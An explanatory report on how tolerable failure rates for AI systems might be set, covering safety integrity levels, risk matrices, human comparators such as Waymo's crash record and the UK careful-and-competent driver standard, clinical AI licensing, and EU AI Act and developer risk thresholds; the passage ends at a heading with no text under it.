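Once a company knows the tolerable frequency of an accident, it can work out how reliable its safeguards must be. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safeguards into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safeguard that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the level depends on how often it fails when needed. For one that works continuously, the level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

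| Level | Fails when needed | Divides the risk by | Dangerous failures per hour, if continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In the chemical plant described earlier, an alarm that the AI system suppresses can lead to an explosion that kills 50 people. The company can work out what kind of automatic shutdown it needs in four steps:

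1. Without a shutdown system, the plant explodes at a rate of 1 in 100 a year.
2. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 covers the whole site. Suppose the company allots a tenth of it to this hazard, or 1 in 50,000.
3. The shutdown system must therefore divide the risk by 500 (0.01 ÷ 0.00002).
4. It may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which is within SIL 2.

The company still has to check the actual figure. A shutdown system that fails once in 150 times is also SIL 2, but it would leave an explosion rate of 1 in 15,000, more than three times the target.

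The shutdown system must also be independent of the AI system. Suppose both read the same pressure sensor, and a fault in that sensor causes 1 in 20 of the AI system's missed alarms that would lead to an explosion without a shutdown. The shutdown system will then fail at least 1 in 20 times it is needed, whatever its rating. The explosion rate will be at least 1 in 2,000, which is above the limit for the whole site.

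### Where risk matrices go wrong

Many organisations skip these calculations and use a risk matrix, the kind of grid that air forces apply to pilots. The risk analyst Tony Cox argued in 2008 that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. This is easy to reproduce with a simple matrix:

| Yearly likelihood | Kills 1 to 9 people | Kills 10 to 99 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Medium | High |
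| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | Medium |

Suppose a building has a 0.9% chance each year of a fire that would kill nine people, and a 1.1% chance of a gas leak that would kill one. The fire causes 0.081 expected deaths a year and the leak 0.011. The matrix rates the fire low and the leak medium, although the fire is seven times worse. Cox found that matrices do worst when the more severe accidents are also the rarer ones, which is the usual pattern in safety.

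The errors in this matrix are limited. It never ranks a risk below one that is less than a tenth of its size, and it always gives different ratings to two risks that differ a hundredfold. That is accurate enough to decide what to examine first, but not to decide whether a system is below a fitness threshold.

Risk matrices for AI have the same weakness. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rates biased output from a language model as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, which covers rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. A developer could reduce the rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200 without changing the rating.

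### What the levels mean for software

A manufacturer can count how often its valves wear out, but software does not wear out. Khlaaf explains that software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from design mistakes and can be removed only by changing the design. Engineers therefore meet a safety integrity level for software mainly by using more rigorous development methods, not by measuring failures.

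Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Instead, the more severe the effects of a failure, the more work the developer must do to find and correct errors. The FAA's reason is that exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible. Safety levels for cars also determine how rigorous the analysis, design and checking must be, according to *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026). Software approved at the strictest aviation level has therefore passed the required checks, but nobody has measured its failure rate as one in a billion hours, which would take an impractical amount of testing.

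Software can still have a failure rate in use. Pai considers a trained model that no longer changes, so the same input always produces the same answer. Its probability of failure is the probability that it receives an input it gets wrong, which depends on where it is used as well as on the model itself. System A, the pharmacy software that misreads 1 in 100 orders from one brand of infusion pump, makes no such errors in a hospital without those pumps. In a hospital where those pumps generate 2% of orders, it fails on 1 order in 5,000.

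Pai applies this idea to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning is only a minor failure, because the pilots should see the sign themselves. Pai derives a limit of 2 in 10,000 per flight for missed signs from the limit for minor failures. The system examines 12 images of each sign. Suppose it needs to recognise the sign in at least six of them, and misses it in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, it overlooks about 1 sign in 20,000, well within the limit.

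But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If fog hides a sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. With the same 10% error rate per image, a system that either recognises a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12 overlooks 1 sign in 10, which is hundreds of times over the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which uses the example of detecting people on railway tracks, warns that risk models often ignore this kind of dependence.

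### What stands in the way for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment works best if engineers can list in advance the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, argue that engineers cannot do this for general-purpose AI used in open-ended settings. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues add in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but cannot divide a neural network into parts this way. Fine-tuning or a new release may also change how the system behaves, and some systems may fail in ways their designers never considered.

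Rigorous development, the usual alternative for software, does not provide the missing assurance for machine-learning models. Khlaaf points out that a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it learns. A developer can therefore check every line of the training program and still not know what the finished model will do with an unusual prescription. Many standard methods for checking software do not apply to models either.

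The data is also weak. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered benchmarks useful for showing what an AI system can do, but not how often harm would follow. Many failures go unreported, and incident reports often don't show what part the AI played. Most current risk models also treat all their uncertain quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. A model with five such quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45.

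Even with better estimates, an assessor would need a limit to compare them with. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. Concorde's regulators could start from the existing accident rate, but emergency triage and similar work may have no recorded failure rate to start from.

These obstacles are much more serious for some uses than for others. Jackson and colleagues are mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks, where attackers adapt and the possible targets are almost endless. A model in a hospital pharmacy has a defined job, and the hospital can calculate a limit on wrong doses, as shown earlier, without a fault tree of the model's internal workings. Khlaaf similarly recommends that developers define the conditions a system will work in before they assess its risk. Aviation regulators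 also approve particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

Where data is scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood in broad bands, such as powers of ten. This avoids false precision, but a band can include the limit. Suppose assessors put the risk of an explosion at another plant between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 is inside that band, so the estimate alone can't show whether the plant is acceptable. The FAA advises manufacturers to build in extra caution when they cannot validate critical data. The company could do the same by assuming the worst figure, 1 in 1,000, and adding an independent shutdown system that works at least four times in five, which would bring the risk within HSE's limit. This is probably easier than narrowing the estimate.

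## Must an AI system be safer than the person it replaces?

If there is no agreed failure rate, an assessor can compare an AI system with the person who does the job now. Most people would accept that a replacement should do at least as well. But some workers do the job better than others, some use AI themselves, and in some places nobody does the job, so the assessor has to choose what to compare the system with.

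### Five comparators for one clinic

Suppose an AI system seeing patients at a rural clinic would miss a dangerous illness in 30 of every 10,000. The other figures below are also assumed.

| Comparator | Dangerous illnesses missed per 10,000 patients | Does the AI system pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average clinician | 40 | Yes |
| Careful and competent clinician | 25 | No |
| Best available specialist | 10 | No |
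| Average clinician using the AI system | 20 | No |
| No service | 150 | Yes |

To find out whether giving the system the role would reduce total harm, the assessor should compare it with what would happen otherwise. If a clinic could keep its clinicians and give them the system as an aid, replacing them with it would lead to ten more missed illnesses per 10,000 patients. A clinic that has lost its last clinician would miss 120 fewer by using the system. The best specialist is rarely the right comparison, because few of these patients would see one.

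Patients are entitled to expect a careful and competent clinician, which may be better than what they get. The average includes clinicians who were exhausted or drunk, or who should have lost their licences, and it seems wrong to excuse a machine's errors because such people make them too. But if the clinic can hire only average clinicians, holding the system to the higher standard means missing 40 illnesses instead of 30.

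### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a statement of safety principles and use it to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The statement aims to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles.

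A vehicle can be as safe as a careful, competent driver without making the roads safer, or the reverse. Suppose that over some distance average drivers have 100 serious crashes and careful, competent drivers have 60. A self-driving car that has 80 would make the roads safer by replacing average drivers, but it would be less safe than a careful, competent driver. A car that has 50 would be safer than either, but if its convenience led people to travel more than twice as far, the total number of serious crashes would rise.

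The phrase comes from the law on human driving, where it is the benchmark for safe driving, as *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains. In June, the Department for Transport published a draft statement in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that ran until 9 September. The final version is due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), which represents British insurance brokers.

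Under the draft, automated vehicles must be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had also considered requiring them to be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but on little else. The department rejected a standard above "careful and competent", partly because nobody has defined one and partly because it would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation that uses the same phrase. It also expects that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could save lives.

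The draft lists ten principles and sets no numerical target. Most of the principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and taking care around cyclists. The department considered requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures are available only after the vehicle is on the road. Any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

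The department reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will, collectively, be as safe as those drivers. That inference is weaker for software than for people. A learner who gives way to a cyclist during the driving test will almost certainly do so the next day, but software that gives way during the test might still fail to do so when the sun is low behind the cyclist.

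Behavioural tests can still identify a bad system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It showed 6 of the 14 competencies they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A regulator therefore can't assume that one company's good record applies to another company's cars.

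### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence of low crash rates comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crash rates with those of the average driver of a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, and it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

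| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row depends on very few crashes. Waymo counts 55 fewer than expected, which implies about 3 instead of 58, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. In the second row, Waymo raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

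*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier, peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles. Crashes between vehicles at intersections that injured someone were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

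The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports that companies file with the US government and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers reported by Smart Cities Dive. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between about 60% and 76%.

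Results varied by city. IIHS found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's figures for injury crashes show a 90% reduction. The two studies cover different years and outcomes, and Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the researchers had only about 555,000 miles of data there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the four-city rate, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, which is too few to conclude much from the difference.

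Neither comparison includes freeways. Waymo hasn't driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately, and it can't adjust for the time of day. It also pools data from different versions of its software, so an update that made the cars worse might not show in the total. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Many driverless cars are also empty when they crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all US operators, found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes by human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is good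 evidence that the cars avoid collisions. But empty miles transport nobody, and if half of Waymo's miles were empty (an assumed figure), it would have 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, 64% below the human rate instead of 82%.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. A Swiss Re and Waymo study of insurance claims partly addresses this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars.

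Nobody has compared Waymo's crash rate with that of careful and competent drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. But Waymo's rate would be higher only if careful drivers had fewer than 18 injury crashes for every 100 that average drivers have. That seems unlikely, since the count includes crashes that other people cause, and careful drivers can't avoid all of those.

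### How safe does the public want driverless cars to be?

The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three parts of the UK to find out what people think of the careful-and-competent standard. Participants moderately supported it, and were more accepting when they understood that it requires better driving than the average driver's. Many found the phrase ambiguous. One suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark, and others liked the idea.

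A survey by DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that making automated vehicles safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. Describing the vehicles' safety features was more persuasive than pointing out human error. *Automated vehicles*, which summarises both studies, gives no figure for how much safer the public wants the vehicles to be. Few people have used the technology, so what they say in workshops and surveys is weak evidence of what they would accept in practice.

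The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices in the United States, thinks the public asks too much of automated vehicles. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, as saying that people have expected these vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. Public opinion matters even where it is inconsistent, because a safe car that people refuse to use won't prevent any crashes. Pedestrians' consent matters too, because unlike passengers, they haven't chosen to be around Waymo's cars.

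### RAND's case against waiting

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used a model to compare introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years until they are much safer. According to Waymo's summary of the study, early deployment could prevent more harm. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but simple arithmetic supports it under certain assumptions.

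Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars could take over half of all driving. Cars that are 10% safer than the average driver are ready now, and cars that are 90% safer will be ready in ten years. Using the first kind now would prevent 50 deaths a year, or 500 by the time the better cars arrive. If the better cars arrive on the same date either way, waiting for them leads to 500 more deaths.

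Each assumption is open to challenge:

- Early crashes could turn the public against driverless cars and delay the better ones. The better cars would prevent 450 deaths a year instead of 50, so a delay of 15 months would cancel the 500 lives saved. On the other hand, experience on the road could bring the better cars forward.
- The cars might not really be 10% safer. If they are 10% more dangerous, early use costs 500 lives over the decade, and it takes far more driving to detect a 10% difference than an 82% one.
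- People might travel more. With cars that are 10% safer, 11 extra miles for every 100 miles of human driving they replace would cancel the benefit. With cars that are 82% safer, it would take more than 450 extra miles.

These objections are serious for a car barely better than average, but much weaker for one with Waymo's record. On ordinary streets in cities like those where Waymo already operates, insisting on near-perfection would probably lead to more deaths. But RAND's argument does not justify releasing a system whose advantage is small and uncertain.

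### Licensing AI like a doctor

A medical board requires a new doctor to pass examinations, work under supervision and stay within her competence, but she doesn't have to be safer than the doctor she replaces. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) explores a similar system for clinical AI. US regulators currently treat such software as a medical device, an approach designed for narrow tasks, but a language model can help with many kinds of clinical work.

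Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how the scheme would work. A system would first be tested on specified skills and then go through a "residency", a supervised pilot in an accredited health system. Its licence would state which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy, and each hospital could set tighter limits. The system would be retested every year with updated tests. A board would investigate complaints and could require a patch, put the system on probation or revoke its licence.

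The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable when a system has a restricted licence or performs a high-risk function, and the developer would become liable as the system gains independence. This would encourage careful supervision, but it would give the developer less reason to prevent errors in the most dangerous work, even though only the developer may be able to correct the underlying fault. It would be better for the developer to share liability from the start.

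*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) makes a similar proposal with an explicit human benchmark. A system would have to at least match the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialist examinations. Bergman explains the remaining steps in an interview with Penn LDI. The system would treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases, and then receive a licence for one setting, renewable every year or two. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. Congress would create a federal office to run the scheme.

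Half of all human candidates score below the median, and many of them presumably become doctors, so the examination would be stricter for AI than for people. Passing it would still be weak evidence of safety, because systems that do well on tests of medical knowledge can give dangerous advice, as *First, do NOHARM* found. The supervised period is a better test, but the board would again have to choose a comparator to decide what counts as adequate performance. Bergman also wants hospitals to measure results on their own patients, because good figures from a vendor don't guarantee good results locally.

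His example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. Some of its patients now wait weeks or drive for hours to see someone, so the system should be compared with late or distant care, not with no care at all. The system would also hand serious cases to a human, so a clinic without doctors would have to find one elsewhere.

Bergman accepts that AI can help existing clinicians see more patients, but argues that this can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors. Where clinicians are available, a clinician using AI is the fairer comparison and the harder one to beat. Bressman warns that clinicians who rely on AI could lose skills or never acquire them. If that happened, the same AI system would compare better with human clinicians each year without having improved.

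### When harm moves to different people

Driverless cars could make a city safer overall and still put some people in more danger. Suppose they reduce the city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60. Deaths among people in cars fall from 80 to 20, but pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 40. The British draft says vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", a standard these cars would almost certainly fail to meet.

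Banning the cars would lead to 40 more deaths a year, but allowing them would double the risk to pedestrians so that other people could travel more safely. HSE's upper limits on individual risk exist to prevent that sort of unfairness. The regulator should first find out why the cars hit pedestrians and whether slower speeds or a restricted area would prevent it. If nothing works, it has to choose between fewer deaths and a fairer distribution of risk.

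Waymo's figures show no such shift. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, cyclists by 86% and motorcyclists by 82%. But the mix of crashes did change. In the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them from behind (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with once for human drivers. The drivers behind appear to be safer too, since Smart Cities Dive reports that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones.

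Careful drivers could be worse off even if self-driving cars make car users safer as a group. Someone with half the average driver's risk of a crash who switches to a self-driving car that is 10% safer than the average driver increases their own risk by 80%. Requiring the car to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, rather than the average one, protects them.

Some harms do not appear in crash statistics. To match police data, Waymo's comparison leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if the car contributed to it. A stationary car that blocks an ambulance may cause a death without a crash. The British draft has a separate principle on emergency services, and regulators should count such incidents separately too.

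New kinds of error raise the same question in medicine. Suppose the clinic's AI system misses 30 illnesses where the average clinician would miss 40, but any clinician would have caught ten of those 30. If nobody can predict who those ten patients will be, everyone's risk has fallen, and each patient has a reason to prefer the system. But if all ten speak little English, patients like them may be worse off than before, and the clinic should send them to a human clinician.

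## What risk limits do AI laws and developers set?

A regulator that compares an AI system with a human worker still has to decide how much risk to accept. The EU's AI Act requires the risk from "high-risk" systems to be acceptable, but sets no maximum failure rate. These systems include AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and AI in products such as medical devices. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work, and several large developers have written their own policies. Nearly all of these rules let the company that makes the system set the numerical risk limit.

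### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 9* requires the provider to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and make sure that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". Suppose the hospital pharmacy can tolerate one wrong dose in 500,000 orders, and its AI system has ten unrelated faults that each cause one wrong dose in a million orders. Each fault is within the limit, but together they cause one wrong dose in 100,000 orders, which is five times the limit.

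The article doesn't specify who judges, but the provider runs the risk management process and so makes the first judgement. Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A maximum rate of wrong doses would be one such threshold. The article gives neither a figure nor a method for working one out.

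*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and resistance to errors and attacks. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so a hospital, for example, can check the declared figure against its own records.

The Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that the person must be able to override the system, not just be present. Regulators can't easily observe that ability and can check only that the deployer assigned and trained someone. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites a randomised study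 in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Article 14 doesn't require overseers to catch any particular share of errors, although that share affects how many errors the system can be allowed to make, as in the pharmacy. The article sets one minimum, for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

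### How much residual risk is acceptable?

Lawyers have disagreed about what "acceptable" should mean since the Act was a draft. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach unworkable and recommended amendments to let providers consider costs and benefits and give them more guidance from regulators. Article 9 of the final Act requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible" and does not mention cost. Read literally, it could require a company to spend a large sum on a tiny reduction in risk.

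*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act using the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to stop spending, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combines it with an upper limit on risk, which Article 9 of the Act lacks. Suppose a system causes one death a year and the only fix costs £100 million a year. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the fix costs 50 times its benefit. That is grossly disproportionate, so the principle would allow the provider to sell the system without the fix. A regulator would need a separate limit to stop the sale.

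### Standards and dates

Technical standards could supply some of the missing figures. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write and the EU cites in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Without a standard, each provider has to devise its own way to prove compliance, which makes it hard for assessors to compare providers' evidence.

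Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a general AI standard cannot set useful limits for every sector. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They recommend general standards for how to test a system, and a "profile" for each sector that specifies what a system must achieve there. A profile for hospital triage could set the minimum share of seriously ill patients that the system must detect, and require its confidence estimates to be accurate for every demographic group. A railway profile could use the same tests with different limits.

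Even a good test may give different results on different days, because many AI models can answer the same question in several ways. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want laboratories to report how much their measurements vary. They suggest releasing a system in stages when nobody knows the right threshold, and monitoring it to detect harm early. Staged release may be reasonable for a triage assistant whose advice a nurse checks, but it is much less reasonable for a system whose first serious failure could black out a city.

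The work on standards has been slow. In 2025 the European Commission listed the lack of harmonised standards among the problems that could prevent the high-risk rules from taking effect properly, and proposed amending the Act. The amendment, called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed those rules:

- Stand-alone systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, must comply from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that the original date was 2 August 2026.
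- AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, must comply from 2 August 2028, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator.

In October 2026, Articles 9, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act are not yet binding. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the European Commission will issue guidelines on parts of the risk management rules. A grid operator that buys an AI system this year will have to set its own requirements in the contract.

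### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The rules for general-purpose models use different kinds of limit. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish three. The examples of capability and risk thresholds in the table are invented.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Calculations used to train the model | 10²⁵ operations | Choosing which models to examine closely |
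| Capability | What the model can do | Finding flaws in power-grid software | Deciding when a model needs more safeguards |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | One blackout in 1,000 years from attacks that use the model | Helping to set capability thresholds |

The AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", and it gives their providers extra duties. Compute is easy to measure and can be forecast before training starts, but it is a poor guide to harm. A model's capabilities are a better guide, though harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access, and how well their targets are defended.

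Koessler and colleagues propose that developers use a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. The developer first decides how much risk is tolerable, then maps how the model could lead to harm, and finally identifies the capability at which the risk would become too high without more safeguards.

Suppose a developer will tolerate one blackout in 1,000 years from cyberattacks that use its model, and that 200 criminal groups try to attack a grid each year. A model that can only write convincing emails raises each group's yearly chance of success by one in a million. Across 200 groups, that is one extra blackout in 5,000 years, which is within the limit. A model that can find flaws in control software raises each group's chance by one in 100,000, or one extra blackout in 500 years. This is twice the limit, so the developer should set the capability threshold at the ability to find such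 flaws. The developer may release a model that reaches this threshold only with safeguards that stop at least half of the attacks.

A developer that skips the calculation can easily set the wrong threshold. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict when other defences already make the harm unlikely. It can also lead a company to tolerate much more risk from one capability than from another, whereas a limit on expected deaths or financial losses would apply equally to both. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

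### Why not rely on risk estimates directly?

If the developer in the example had a reliable estimate of its model's risk, it could compare the estimate with the limit and ignore capabilities. Koessler and colleagues advise against depending on such estimates because they are still highly unreliable. There is little data on past incidents, and developers and governments each hold only part of the relevant information. In the grid example, if there were 2,000 groups instead of 200, even the model that only writes emails would cause one extra blackout in 500 years.

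General-purpose models have so many uses that nobody can foresee every consequence. Koessler and colleagues therefore want regulators to specify which harms a company must count. They think limits on frontier developers are most justified for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible.

A strict limit also gives a company a reason to underestimate its risk. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate the probability of each stage of an attack, so that none of them controls the final estimate. A biological attack, for example, can be split into five stages, from having the idea to releasing the weapon. Using separate assessors makes manipulation harder, but errors in the same direction still multiply. If each of the five assessors estimates half the true probability for their stage, the combined estimate will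 be 1/32 of the true risk.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company could keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimate suggests is too lenient, if the capability is very beneficial or the estimate looks unreliable. This is reasonable when the estimates are poor, but it also gives a company an excuse to ignore the limit whenever it is inconvenient. They suggest that a company that crosses a risk threshold could be required to notify a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release, and this would make the excuse harder to use.

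### The EU's code of practice

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

A company that signs must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. It must also define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must justify why the way it uses these tiers keeps risk acceptable. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it.

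The company must include a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do and users may get around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins when a model can solve half of a set of hacking problems, and a model solves 40% in the company's tests. If users typically got earlier models to score 15 percentage points higher than they had in the company's tests, the company should treat the score as 55% and the tier as reached.

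Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why it accepts the risk and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions may be the most useful part of the report for later deciding whether the system is fit for a role. For instance, if the justification assumes that only vetted customers will have access, the company needs a new assessment before opening the model to everyone.

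The code sets no maximum probability of harm and allows providers to estimate risk in words alone, such as "moderate" or "critical". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must fix their criteria in advance so that they can't adjust them just before a release. A provider can still choose a lenient limit when it first sets its criteria.

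### What developers' own frameworks contain

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists five large developers that had published frameworks of this kind by November 2025: Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, version 2), Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0), Meta (Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1) and xAI (Risk Management Framework). It lists none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and version 3.0 took effect in February 2026.

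The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks all used capability thresholds when Koessler and colleagues reviewed them in 2024. These thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomous action. A developer tests whether its model has reached a dangerous level of capability in one of these areas and, if it has, adds safeguards before going further. OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what a model could do rather than by the likelihood and severity of harm.

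Few of the limits in these laws and policies contain a number.

| Rule | What it limits | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Residual risk of high-risk systems | None; the provider chooses its test thresholds |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight | None, except that two people must confirm a remote identification |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy | None; the provider declares its own figure |
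| AI Act, general-purpose models | Training compute | 10²⁵ operations |
| Code of practice | Systemic risk | None; the company defines measurable tiers |
| Developers' frameworks (2024) | Dangerous capabilities | No clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm |

The most precise number in the table is an amount of computing, not a level of harm. Article 9 and the code both let a company choose a numerical failure rate, but its competitors can choose different ones.

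### A safe model may still be unfit for a hospital or a power grid

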